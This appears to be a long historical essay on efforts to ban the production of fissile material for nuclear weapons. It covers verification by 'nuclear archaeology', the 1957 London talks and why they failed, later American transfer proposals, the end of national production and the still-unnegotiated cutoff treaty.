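Dating a sample doesn't show how much material a country has made, but inspectors can estimate the amount by examining the old plants. Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, proposed this approach in 1993 and called it "nuclear archaeology".

The method works best for reactors with graphite cores. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change tiny impurities in the graphite. Boron-10, for example, absorbs neutrons far more readily than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs. Boron-10 is used up too quickly to provide a record of decades of operation, but other elements, such as titanium, change more slowly. Inspectors take samples from different parts of the core, measure the isotopes and use a computer model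 of the reactor to estimate its total exposure to neutrons. They can then calculate roughly how much plutonium it made and compare the result with the government's declaration.

The margin of error can be as low as a few percent, even for a reactor shut for decades, but that is still a lot of material in a large programme. For the 67.4 tons made at Hanford, an error of 2 percent would be about 1.35 tons, or nearly 170 significant quantities. If a government hid less than that, the graphite alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

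The method also depends on whether suitable parts remain to sample. Heavy-water reactors such as those at Savannah River have no graphite core, so inspectors would have to sample metal parts that stayed in place throughout the reactor's life. Those reactors also made tritium, which uses neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium, so total neutron exposure alone would not show how much plutonium they produced. Researchers at Princeton and at RWTH Aachen University in Germany have worked on distinguishing plutonium production from tritium production and on reconstructing a reactor's history from reprocessing waste. Much of this work uses simulations, and governments would have to provide access to real reactors and waste tanks to test how well the methods perform.

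Enrichment plants are harder still to check. Inspectors can study stored tails and old operating records, but one plant may have made several grades of uranium over the years, and workers may have blended the tails or removed the equipment.

### The South African case

South Africa gave the IAEA a chance to check the past production of a country that had built nuclear weapons. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after dismantling its weapons. In March 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that the country had built six. All six used highly enriched uranium from a single pilot plant, which had operated from the late 1970s until 1990.

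The IAEA examined the plant's detailed operating records and compared the uranium going in with the product and tails coming out. Its first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235, which is common when the tails are hard to measure. South African officials gave inspectors access to facilities, records and people who had worked in the programme. In 1993, after further checks, the agency concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration, and it found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

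This shows that inspectors can check past production when the government cooperates and the programme is small. If a country has made one ton of uranium-235, an error of 2 percent is 20 kilograms, slightly less than one significant quantity. The same percentage of the 864.4 tons in the American account would be about 17 tons, or nearly 700 significant quantities. The Soviet Union would also have been much less willing to cooperate in 1957 than South Africa was in 1993.

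South Africa had also agreed to keep no weapons, so any undeclared bomb material would have been a clear violation. Under the American proposals, if inspectors had found such material in the Soviet Union, Soviet officials could have said it was exempt.

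## Why did the Soviet Union, Britain and France resist, and why did the talks fail?

In 1957 the Soviet Union would agree to end the production of nuclear weapons only if governments also destroyed the weapons they already had. Britain and France publicly supported the American cutoff proposal, but it threatened both their nuclear programmes. Britain had only about 20 warheads, and France was still preparing to test its first.

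### What the Soviet government said in 1957

The Soviet delegation presented a two-stage disarmament plan when the London session opened on 18 March. Four days later the Soviet Government (1957) explained the plan to China in a memorandum. In the first stage, governments would renounce the use of nuclear weapons and stop keeping them on foreign soil. In the second stage, in 1959, they would stop producing the weapons and destroy their stockpiles.

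Stassen soon offered a cutoff in the same year, so the main disagreement was about the stockpiles. Moscow wanted everyone to destroy them in the same stage that ended production, although it had already admitted that a country could make weapons in secret.

In a statement the United Nations recorded on 27 August, the Soviet government said it had offered its shorter list of 30 April because the United States and its allies had categorically refused a total ban. The list included a separate halt to tests and a solemn promise not to use nuclear weapons. Neither step would have required anyone to destroy a weapon or stop making new ones.

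Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, criticised the cutoff at the General Assembly on 10 October. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 867th Meeting*, his main objection was that countries could still make bombs from material they had already produced, so the number of weapons would rise. He also argued that a cutoff without a ban would in effect legalise nuclear weapons, which would make a later ban harder to reach.

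Gromyko was right that countries could still make bombs from old material. The American decisions of May would have partly met his objection by moving material that was not in weapons to other uses, but the four-power paper of August had no such rule. However, it was unfair of him to compare the cutoff with abolition rather than with having no agreement. Without an agreement, countries could make bombs from both old and new material, so the number of bombs would rise further than under a cutoff.

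Gromyko's argument about legalisation was weaker. The Western paper did permit a country to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, but no treaty prohibited their use at the time, so the paper would not have removed an existing ban.

Gromyko proposed instead that governments promise not to use nuclear weapons for five years and then reconsider the question. This would also have left every existing weapon in place, and inspectors would have had nothing to check. But the Western powers relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army, so the promise would have hurt them more, whereas a cutoff would have limited the growth of the smaller Soviet arsenal.

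Allan Noble, the British delegate, answered Gromyko four days later. The United Nations' *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* records his complaint that the Soviet proposals would neutralise the West's nuclear protection and leave the Soviet Union with all its own weapons. He thought Moscow's real objection to the cutoff was the one Zorin had given the subcommittee on 8 July, that it would bring a system of control and states would have to hand over information vital to their security.

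The Soviet government had meanwhile sent the Assembly a memorandum on partial disarmament, dated 20 September. Gromyko said it used the troop-reduction figures that the United States had proposed in London. The memorandum made no comparable move towards the West on nuclear weapons. Burr summarises the Soviet answer to the August paper as a call for the "absolute prohibition" of nuclear weapons.

### Britain's small arsenal

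A cutoff that exempts existing stocks favours whoever started first, and Britain had started late. In April 1957 the British government announced that it would cut its armed forces by almost half over five years and rely more on nuclear weapons. If production had stopped in 1959, Britain would have had material for perhaps a few dozen bombs just as it was making those cuts.

Noble nevertheless defended the cutoff in his October speech. He called it the minimum that governments should do about nuclear weapons and the maximum that inspectors could effectively control in a partial agreement. Britain risked little by supporting it publicly, because the Soviet Union had already rejected it.

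British officials were much less accommodating in private. When the State Department consulted them in April 1958 about new disarmament proposals, they rejected the cutoff altogether. According to Burr, they said that even a temporary shutdown of their nuclear plants "could spell economic ruin for the UK", because the country's need for electricity was "desperate".

This argument applied only to Farley's alternative of stopping production altogether, since the usual form of the cutoff let reactors keep running. Even against Farley's alternative it was exaggerated, because nuclear stations supplied only a tiny share of British electricity in 1958, though the government planned to build many more. Burr thinks the more fundamental concern was the weapons programme.

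The British more or less confirmed this a month later, at a NATO meeting in Copenhagen. They told the State Department that they could accept both a cutoff and a halt to tests if there was a proper verification system and if the United States would "provide us with the material needed to complete our weapons program".

The United States met much of the second condition in an agreement it signed with Britain in July 1958 and extended in 1959. It agreed to share information on weapon design and to supply fissile material and tritium. In partial exchange, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tons of plutonium between 1960 and 1979. Over the same period, Britain received about 7.5 tons of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Britain could therefore build up its arsenal faster than with its own plants alone.

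The agreement was meant to do more than compensate Britain for a cutoff. In October 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower had promised Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to allow closer nuclear cooperation. But the Copenhagen conversation shows that Britain wanted American weapons material in return for consenting to a cutoff.

The August 1957 paper would have complicated this, because from the cutoff date it allowed the parties to transfer fissile material to one another only for non-weapons purposes. Britain would have had to receive its American material before that date or get the other governments to change the text. The United States could apparently have supplied finished bombs instead, because the paper allowed a country to transfer complete nuclear weapons if the recipient agreed to use them only in self-defence.

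### France's deadline

France had no nuclear weapons, but it had been running a plutonium-producing reactor at Marcoule since January 1956. According to the State Department record of the April 1957 meeting in Washington, Stassen said that Jules Moch, the French delegate, had warned him that France would be ready to test a weapon within two years. Moch said it would be impossible to stop the French programme unless governments took some definite action at least six months before then.

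Moch's deadline was therefore about October 1958. The United States expected a treaty to take effect three months earlier, in July, but the cutoff itself would not have started until April 1959 at the earliest. This schedule might have satisfied Moch if he counted a treaty and a halt to tests as definite action, but it was too slow if he meant the cutoff itself.

Moch badly wanted an agreement, so he had a reason to make the deadline sound firm. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, about ten months later than he had predicted.

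France's main condition for holding back from nuclear weapons was that the nuclear powers stop producing material for them. At the last London meeting, on 6 September, Moch said that a cutoff was the only way to halt the nuclear arms race. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (1957), he argued that a test ban alone would neither slow the race nor stop other countries from acquiring weapons. In October, Noble argued more generally that countries without nuclear weapons could not reasonably be expected to give up indefinitely the right to make them while the nuclear powers kept that right.

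Moch said that nobody could yet verify that the nuclear powers had destroyed their weapons, and that destruction would have to wait until inspection in other areas had restored some confidence. His position was therefore compatible with the exemption for existing stocks.

The exemption might even have helped France. Since the August paper did not require other countries to renounce nuclear weapons, France could have made plutonium until the cutoff and put it into bombs afterwards. The arsenal would have been very small, and France could not have tested its bomb design during the suspension. But a country close to its first bomb would have had a strong incentive to produce as much fissile material as it could before the cutoff.

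The American compensation for Britain was not available to France. When Congress changed the law in 1958, it restricted the most sensitive cooperation to allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which Britain had done and France had not.

### Zorin's refusal

Zorin rejected the four-power paper on 29 August, the day the Western delegations presented it. *Russia Rejects Arms Plan* (The Press, 1957) reported that Western officials were surprised he condemned it without consulting Moscow or asking for clarification. He seemed to have arrived with instructions to denounce it.

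That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the Soviet government had ignored the proposals. Stassen had given Zorin a detailed version three months earlier, and Eisenhower had announced the new terms for a test suspension on 21 August. Two days before the Western paper appeared, Zorin read out his government's statement that the talks had not advanced "one inch" and that the West was using them to deceive the public.

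Moch described the Soviet reply as like a knife thrust. By the autumn the main differences were these:

| Issue | Soviet position | Western position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Promise not to use them for five years | Permit use in self-defence |
| Nuclear tests | Stop for two or three years, whatever happens on other issues | Stop for one year, with a possible second year |
| Production for weapons | End it together with the destruction of existing weapons | End it a month after inspection is in place |
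| Troop reductions | Commit to three rounds now | Commit to the first round only |
| Foreign troops and bases | Start reducing them | Wait until confidence has improved |
| Inspection | Agree on the measures first, then on how to inspect them | Agree on inspection as part of each measure |

### The inseparability clause

The August paper's provisions were inseparable, so the Soviet Union could get a halt to tests only by also accepting the cutoff, a limit on its army and inspection of much of its territory. In return, it could be sure of only one year without tests. The halt would continue for a second year only if every party concerned was satisfied with progress on inspecting the cutoff, so the United States or Britain could have blocked the extension.

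Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, said in a cable of 3 September that from the Soviet point of view the proposals were heavily weighted in the West's favour. He thought the United States should not expect Moscow to accept them, or treat a refusal as a fair test of whether Moscow wanted an agreement. In November he still believed the Soviet government genuinely wanted a first step on disarmament.

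Thompson's opinion survives in a report that Stassen's office prepared and Lay circulated in December. Stassen was using the report to argue that the United States should offer the measures separately, so he had a reason to quote an ambassador who supported his case. Still, Thompson had reached his judgement within a week of the rejection, and it fits the contents of the paper.

The clause helps explain why the talks did not produce a test suspension. The two sides were close on how long a suspension should last, and on 7 June the Soviet delegation had agreed to monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union. But Noble insisted that the two sides could not separate a suspension from disarmament, because countries could go on making any number of bombs without testing.

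Britain also had its own reason to keep the measures together. It had not yet perfected the hydrogen bomb, and did not have a fully successful test until 8 November 1957. As long as Moscow refused the cutoff, Britain could go on testing while saying it supported a suspension. Gromyko blamed Britain and France for much of the failure, and said some British politicians openly wanted to catch up with the other nuclear powers first.

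But the clause doesn't explain why the Soviet Union rejected the cutoff. Gromyko objected to the cutoff itself, and nothing he said suggests he would have accepted it if the West had dropped everything else.

### Unequal stocks and the fear of inspection

At the end of 1957 the Soviet Union had about an eighth as many warheads as the United States. A cutoff would have made it difficult to catch up, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to refuse. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, made a similar point in 1964, but he was not explaining his government's 1957 decision.

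The American lead was probably one reason for Soviet resistance, though this is not proven. Neither Gromyko's speech in October nor the March memorandum to China mentions it as a reason, but Soviet leaders claimed to be at least level with the United States, so they could hardly say in public that they needed more time. Gromyko's complaint about old material is also consistent with this motive, since the country with the most old material could make the most bombs from it.

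The evidence that Soviet leaders feared inspection is better because some of it comes from private Soviet documents. In its memorandum to China, the Soviet government said it would tell its delegation to oppose turning the discussion to supervision, which it said the West had wanted all along. This fits Stassen's reports that Soviet leaders feared what inspection would do to their regime.

The Soviet government was willing to allow some inspection. It accepted stations to monitor a test ban and offered to open some areas to aerial photography. Monitoring stations would have detected explosions, but inspectors at a plutonium plant could have learned how much it was able to make. If the Soviet Union was as far behind in fissile material as the warhead totals suggest, inspectors might have discovered this, which would have been a reason to keep them out.

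The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. Moch complained that the West had submitted fairly detailed studies of inspection in 1955 and 1956 and had never received a reply. When the Western delegates pressed Zorin, he said they should first agree on what inspectors would inspect and then discuss how. Each position was reasonable on its own, because a government can't design an inspection system before it knows what the treaty limits, and it shouldn't accept a limit before it knows whether anyone can check it.

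### Germany and the inspection zones

The Soviet government cared at least as much about American weapons in Europe as about American plutonium production. In a private meeting on 16 April, Zorin told Stassen that American bases near the Soviet border were an old problem, but that nuclear-armed units, especially in Germany, had recently made it urgent. He wanted both sides to reduce their forces there as part of a limited agreement. Stassen answered that the subcommittee was not the place to negotiate European political questions.

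The Soviet plan banned the stationing of nuclear weapons in a zone covering both German states. At the end of April the Soviet delegation also proposed that the great powers cut their troops in Germany by a third. Stassen told Zorin that such a large cut in American forces there would be unreasonable in a first agreement.

The Western governments had their own problems over Germany. On 29 July the United States, Britain, France and West Germany declared that comprehensive disarmament would first require German reunification. But Stassen had told the April meeting that British and French commercial interests opposed a first agreement because they feared German competition and thought an agreement would make reunification easier.

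Soviet leaders also feared that the United States would give West Germany nuclear weapons. Stassen assured Zorin in April that American law prohibited this. But the August paper allowed transfers of complete weapons for self-defence, so if Congress had changed the law, the treaty would not have stopped the United States from giving West Germany such weapons. The British might have welcomed this exception for themselves, but it made the paper worse for the Soviet Union on the issue that worried it most.

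The proposed inspection zones were also lopsided. The Far East zone in the Soviet plan of 30 April would have opened 32 percent of Soviet territory and 77 percent of American territory to aerial inspection. Stassen objected that the Soviet part was relatively undeveloped, while the American part included test sites and many large air bases. The European zone ran from the Greenwich meridian to 25 degrees east. It covered both German states and most of France but only a narrow strip of the Soviet Union.

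In August the West instead asked the Soviet Union to open all its territory to inspection, in return for inspection of all of the United States and Canada. If Moscow refused, the West would accept a smaller zone around the Arctic. It would not discuss any zone in Europe until the Soviet Union agreed to one of these, so Moscow could not get inspection of West Germany alone.

These disputes would have made any package difficult to negotiate. They were less important to the cutoff itself, since inspectors could have visited plutonium plants while Germany's future remained unsettled, but the inseparability clause made them obstacles to the cutoff as well.

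### Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully on 21 August 1957, the same day Eisenhower announced his offer of a longer test suspension. Moscow announced the flight on 26 August, three days before the Western paper, and launched the first satellite on 4 October. Soviet leaders may have thought they could get better terms by waiting. They also had a new reason to keep making fissile material, because the missiles would need warheads.

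The timing makes it unlikely that the missile was the main cause of the Soviet refusal. In March the Soviet government had tied an end to production to the destruction of stockpiles, and Zorin had raised his security objection to the cutoff on 8 July, before the missile's first successful flight. The missile may have made it easier to say no in August, but the Soviet position on the cutoff had not changed.

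The Soviet Union therefore refused the cutoff more because of inspection and, probably, its smaller stock of fissile material than because of missiles or Germany. A separate agreement on tests had a better chance, but the West gave it up by insisting on the whole package.

### The General Assembly vote

At the 6 September meeting, the Western delegations wanted the subcommittee to meet again in New York on 1 October, or after the Assembly's general debate if that ended later. Zorin refused to set a date until the Assembly had discussed disarmament. Moch blamed him for throwing away the chance of a final effort before 82 governments debated the issue.

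The Western powers then asked the Assembly to endorse their main proposals, including the cutoff and transfers from existing stocks. Moch argued that agreement was not possible for the moment and that the Assembly should choose by majority vote. Krishna Menon, the Indian delegate, thought this was a mistake. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Eight Hundred and Eighty-Fifth Meeting* (1957), he says that disarmament depends on agreement between the great powers, and that the Assembly would only worsen the deadlock by backing one side.

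The Assembly adopted the Western resolution on 14 November by 56 votes to 9, with 15 abstentions. The Soviet bloc cast all nine votes against. Most of the world's governments now supported the cutoff, but the Soviet Union, whose consent it most needed, did not.

The majority was weaker than it looked. On 19 November the Assembly voted on an Indian resolution to suspend tests under inspection without the rest of the Western package. Lay's document records 24 votes in favour, 34 against and 20 abstentions. The United States won, but no African country and only four Asian countries voted with it. This worried Stassen, who believed the United States was competing with the Soviet Union on both continents.

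By then the Soviet Union had given up on the subcommittee, where it faced four NATO members. It had complained about this to China in March. On 27 October it proposed a permanent disarmament commission open to every UN member, according to a document list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In early November it announced that it would no longer take part in the existing commission or its subcommittee. The Assembly enlarged the commission to 25 members on 19 November, but the Soviet Union still refused to attend, and the London Subcommittee never met again.

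## What happened to the cutoff idea after 1957?

After the London Subcommittee collapsed, the United States kept proposing a cutoff for more than a decade, but the Soviet Union refused. Both countries later stopped making fissile material for weapons, as did Britain, France and China, all without a treaty and after making about as much as they wanted. Governments still haven't negotiated a cutoff treaty, partly because they can't agree on whether it should cover existing stocks.

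### Separating the cutoff from the package

In early January 1958 Stassen asked the National Security Council to give up the all-or-nothing offer of August 1957. He wanted to begin with a two-year halt to nuclear tests and two inspection zones against surprise attack, and leave the cutoff for later. According to the minutes that ICAAD hosts, he said the cutoff would need a "long-drawn-out, detailed, and comprehensive inspection system", although seven months earlier he had told Zorin that a comparatively simple one would do. He added that a surprise attack takes relatively few nuclear weapons and an adequate defence takes many more, so a poorly inspected cutoff would favour an attacker who cheated.

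Dulles wanted to stand firm for the time being. In the same minutes from ICAAD, he pointed out that the August offer was only four months old, and that the Soviets had taken two years to agree to an armistice in Korea. He said he might have supported Stassen on technical and military grounds, but he thought a retreat would look like a Soviet victory and weaken the alliance.

The State Department soon moved in Stassen's direction. In March 1958 Philip Farley, its special assistant for atomic energy, recommended a three-year test halt independent of a cutoff, and a cutoff independent of any other measure. Burr reports that the CIA wanted the United States to announce a short halt to its own production to pressure Moscow. In August the administration settled on a three-year test suspension, to be extended only if the parties had made satisfactory progress on inspection, according to the Office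 of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November and did not start again until 1961. In 1963 they signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

Separating the measures therefore helped with tests but not with the cutoff. The Soviet Union still didn't want a cutoff, even when it no longer came with limits on its army or inspection zones in Europe.

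Some Western officials were counting on the Soviets to refuse a cutoff. In late August 1959 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Herter that there was no real chance of the Soviets accepting one, so it was "a good proposal to press for political effect". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting also records Herter's reply that he did not want to be "trapped again" by a proposal whose scientific basis turned out to be weak once the Soviets agreed to negotiate. This had just happened in the test talks, where new data showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than American experts had believed. Lloyd had said that the British nuclear scientist Sir William Penney could discuss the cutoff with American experts when he visited the United States soon, and Herter welcomed the suggestion that they begin with technical talks on inspection.

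### The debate of 18 February 1960

Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris in May 1960, and the State Department wanted the American proposals to include a cutoff. Coolidge had just advised against it, and the Joint Chiefs agreed with him. Their chairman, General Nathan Twining, complained to Defense Secretary Thomas Gates that the State Department was judging proposals by their political appeal instead of their effect on American security (*Memorandum From Twining to Gates*). The Chiefs wanted to keep the American nuclear advantage until the communist countries could no longer wage war successfully or an international force could guarantee the peace. They also opposed making any proposal solely to gather intelligence.

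When the National Security Council met on 18 February, Herter argued that the United States could safely stop producing fissile material because of the ten-to-one lead in stockpiles he claimed it had. He also argued that stopping would help prevent other countries from building nuclear weapons. Two days earlier, Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, had written that the United States already had more than enough fissile material for its bombers to retaliate against a Soviet attack.

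As Burr recounts, Gates and Twining replied that air-defence and anti-missile weapons needed a lot of fissile material. They also feared that world opinion could "force us into a moratorium", meaning that the United States would stop production before inspectors were in place. The fear was reasonable, since the United States had by then gone more than a year without testing and still had no treaty.

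Eisenhower sided with Herter. He called Gates's objections "one-sided and in a vacuum", because inspectors would get broad access to the whole Soviet Union. *Memorandum From Farley to Merchant* records the decision that the United States would agree to a cutoff immediately, on the sole condition that inspection was agreed and effectively installed.

The ten-to-one claim did not win over the Pentagon. A favourable ratio gives no extra warheads to a commander who thinks he has too few for air defence. But in July 1961 the Joint Chiefs, under a new chairman, concluded that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous", even though they expected a lead of only three to one when it began. They were now comparing a cutoff with what would happen without one, and thought the Soviet Union might otherwise catch up in battlefield nuclear weapons. They also thought a cutoff would make it considerably harder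 for the Soviets to build missile defences.

The Chiefs attached four conditions: effective verification, freedom for governments to modernise their existing weapons, continued tritium production, and an effective test ban. They warned that their conclusions would not hold if the Soviet Union resumed testing, which it did about six weeks later.

#### Transfers before a cutoff

The Paris summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and American officials went back to revising their proposals. At a meeting in June, John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested reversing the order of the 1957 plan. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting records that he wanted "massive" transfers of fissile material in the first stage and the cutoff in the second, because he thought a cutoff would be as complicated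 to carry out as missile control.

McCone's order had a practical advantage, since inspectors can weigh a transfer without visiting any production plants. But a country whose plants kept running could replace what it had handed over. If it made 20 tons of uranium-235 a year and transferred 50 tons, it would replace the full amount in two and a half years.

Frederick Eaton, the American negotiator in Geneva, objected to postponing the cutoff. He said the United States had pressed it so hard that the Soviets had put a study of ending nuclear weapons production into the first stage of their own plan. The cutoff stayed in the first stage of the American plan. The measures in that stage formed a package at the allies' request, but Eaton said the United States would negotiate any of them separately if the Soviets were willing. On 27 June the Soviet bloc walked out of the talks, and Eaton presented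 the plan to the remaining delegations.

### Tritium

Most modern nuclear weapons contain a little tritium gas, which makes the fission explosion more powerful. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so a weapon loses about 5.5 percent of its tritium in the first year and about a quarter within five years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only a cutoff that covered tritium would have worn down existing arsenals.

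Coolidge told the National Security Council in late 1959 that American delivery systems would become useless after four or five years because the nuclear stockpile would degenerate. Eisenhower was surprised, and State Department officials thought Coolidge was wrong because the American proposal did not cover tritium. In the February debate, Twining and John Irwin of the Defense Department still worried that the United States might have to give up tritium, since the public considered hydrogen bombs worse than other nuclear weapons. Eisenhower replied that the Soviet Union would lose its tritium too, which would "cut down Soviet ability to destroy the United States".

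He had a point, but American officials decided to exclude tritium anyway. The Perkins panel thought some tritium production had to continue to prevent "degraded performance". The Joint Chiefs preferred leaving tritium out of the negotiations to agreeing on a permitted amount, since they couldn't say in advance how much the United States would need. According to Burr, a Defense Department official in November 1961 referred to tritium only as "fuel to maintain weapons stockpiles" and suggested not mentioning it at all unless serious negotiations developed.

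Leaving tritium out of the cutoff made inspection harder. Operators make tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons in a reactor, and a reactor that can do this can usually also make plutonium. So a country could keep a military reactor running after the cutoff, and inspectors would have to check what went into it.

The United States later went 15 years without making tritium, from 1988, when it closed its last production reactor at Savannah River, to 2003, when it began using a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. It kept its remaining weapons working by reusing tritium from those it retired. Over that period about 57 percent of the tritium decayed, and the number of warheads fell by about the same proportion, from roughly 23,000 to 10,000. Coolidge had therefore exaggerated the danger for a country that could retire many of its weapons, though one that wanted to keep every warhead would have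 had much more trouble.

### The transfer offers of the 1960s

In 1957 Stassen's example of a transfer was 200 kilograms. In August 1960 Lodge proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each set aside 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for peaceful uses, which is 1,200 significant quantities. By March 1962 American officials were willing to go up to 50,000 kilograms, or 2,000 significant quantities. They called this a "significant and tangible reduction of weapons capabilities".

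The transfers of fissile material would have had a more tangible effect on the Soviet Union. Burr quotes the 1962 position paper's estimate that, if the two sides transferred equal amounts, "the Soviet stockpile would be depleted before the U.S. stockpile". The paper allowed for proportional transfers if the Soviets objected. By 1969 the American position was that the United States would provide 60 percent and the Soviet Union 40 percent.

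That was more generous than the 55 percent of 1957, but it was still a small correction. Suppose the two countries had 300 and 100 tons, which matches the three-to-one ratio that the Joint Chiefs expected. These are illustrative figures and not estimates of their actual stocks. If they transferred 100 tons in total, the split would have the following effect:

| American and Soviet shares | American stock left | Soviet stock left | Ratio |
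| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50:50 | 250 tons | 50 tons | 5:1 |
| 60:40 | 240 tons | 60 tons | 4:1 |
| 75:25 | 225 tons | 75 tons | 3:1 |

The 60:40 split would have cut the American lead from 200 tons to 180 but raised the ratio of American to Soviet stocks. A Soviet official who wanted equality would hardly have been satisfied with either result.

### Why the Soviet Union refused and American interest faded

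In February 1964 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin gave the clearest explanation of his government's refusal when he asked William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why the Soviets should be expected to accept a cutoff when the United States had been producing fissile material for five years longer. Foster answered that the United States had offered to transfer more material than it asked the Soviets to transfer. The American cable records no reply from Tsarapkin to this point.

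His objection assumes that a fair agreement would take account of the head start, but American officials treated it as a benefit of the agreement. Arthur Barber of the Defense Department wrote in 1963 that a cutoff would "freeze an important U.S. advantage", though he thought its value against the spread of nuclear weapons mattered more. He hoped the Soviets could be persuaded because they must know they could not overcome the American lead in that decade or probably the next. But in 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that Moscow could catch up during the 1970s. If Soviet leaders made a similar estimate, it made sense for them to wait.

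American enthusiasm for a cutoff faded before the Soviets caught up. In 1968, after the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Foster's agency wanted to propose the cutoff again to show that the United States took its disarmament obligations seriously. The Joint Chiefs now said they could not rule out "a potential for significant disadvantage". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later explained that the ratio of American to Soviet stocks was falling rapidly, which made a cutoff "less advantageous, if advantageous at all".

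Seaborg's explanation fits the timing, although he and the Chiefs also cited doubts about verification and uncertainty about future weapons needs. In March 1969 Smith, who had succeeded Foster, told the National Security Council that the United States still had "quite an edge". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs questioned that claim. Richard Nixon decided not to withdraw the proposal, but said "let it rest there". In 1982 Moscow proposed a cutoff itself. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in warheads, and Ronald Reagan had begun a new build-up.

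The country that was ahead tended to favor a cutoff most when it expected to lose its lead. The country that was behind tended to oppose one, especially if it expected to catch up. Both could also decide they had enough material, however unequal their stocks.

### Why production stopped

This is roughly what happened. The Perkins panel had already calculated that the United States could keep a very substantial ability to retaliate with only 20 to 50 percent of the stock it expected to have in 1963. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson cut production and the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons, while Khrushchev announced cuts of his own. The other halts came later:

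| Country | Last highly enriched uranium for weapons | Last plutonium for weapons | Public position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1964 | 1988 | Announced in 1992 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | Late 1980s | 1994 | Announced in 1989 and 1994 |
| Britain | Early 1960s | By 1995 | Announced in 1995 |
| France | 1996 | 1992 | Announced in 1996 |
| China | About 1987 | About 1990 | Never formally announced |

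Diplomacy is the weakest explanation for the American halt. Antinuclear organisations campaigned for a moratorium on plutonium production in the late 1980s, but George H. W. Bush's administration opposed it. When Bush announced a halt in July 1992, production had already been stopped for four years. Diplomacy probably played a larger part in making the halts public commitments, particularly in Britain and France, which announced theirs while governments were discussing a cutoff treaty and a test ban.

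Cost explains some of the timing. Burr attributes the end of American plutonium production in 1988 mainly to environmental problems. The reactors were old, and making them safe would have been expensive. But the United States could have paid for new reactors if it had badly needed plutonium. Instead, it could recover plutonium from thousands of surplus weapons.

Full arsenals therefore seem the best explanation, as long as "full" means that a government had enough for its own plans. China stopped with only a few hundred warheads, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000. It was also the least committed to stopping. Some American officials now worry that its new fast reactors, which are well suited to making weapon-grade plutonium, could supply a larger arsenal.

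Russia's plutonium halt came closest to what Eisenhower had proposed. Three Russian reactors had to keep running after 1994 because they heated and powered two Siberian cities. In 1997 Russia agreed with the United States to keep new plutonium from these reactors out of weapons, and American monitors checked that it stayed in storage. The last of the three reactors closed in 2010. The agreement did not cover Russia's much larger stock of older plutonium, and the monitors didn't need to know the size of that stock.

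### What happened to the old material

The end of the Cold War also made large transfers possible. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, after diluting it to the low enrichment that power reactors use. Deliveries continued until 2013, and for much of that time the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. If the original uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235, the agreement removed about 450 tons of the isotope, nine times the largest amount that American officials had considered in 1962.

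The agreement used the same method as the proposals of 1957. Russia promised a fixed quantity of uranium, and American monitors could follow it through the dilution plants without knowing how much Russia had kept. But the transfer was one-sided, and Russia accepted it because it had far more uranium than it needed and was paid billions of dollars.

Plutonium was harder to dispose of because nobody wanted to buy it, since reactor fuel made from plutonium generally costs more than ordinary uranium fuel. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tons from their weapons programmes, or 4,250 significant quantities. The United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into fuel, but costs rose so far that the government cancelled the project in 2018. It planned instead to dilute the plutonium and bury it. Russia objected that someone could recover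 the diluted plutonium. It had already suspended the agreement in 2016, during the disputes that followed its annexation of Crimea, and formally withdrew in October 2025. Earlier that year Donald Trump had ordered the Energy Department to stop most of the dilution work and offer the plutonium to companies as reactor fuel.

### The treaty that governments have not negotiated

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Its members disagreed about whether it should also cover existing stocks. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, found a compromise in March 1995. The negotiating mandate mentioned only a production ban, but Shannon said in his accompanying report that governments could raise past production during the talks. The 1995 conference that extended the NPT indefinitely also called for the negotiations,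 according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*.

Shannon's compromise let governments agree to negotiate without settling what the negotiations would cover. The talks were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of the 65 members can block a decision. A negotiating committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and accomplished little. In 2006 the United States submitted a draft treaty that had no provisions for verification and would have taken effect once the five nuclear powers in the NPT had joined. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations, but Pakistan then prevented the programme from starting.

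According to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, governments that want the treaty to cover existing stocks tend to call it a fissile material treaty, while those that want only a production ban keep the word "cut-off". Whether the treaty covers existing stocks matters most for material that is not in weapons, such as old civilian plutonium.

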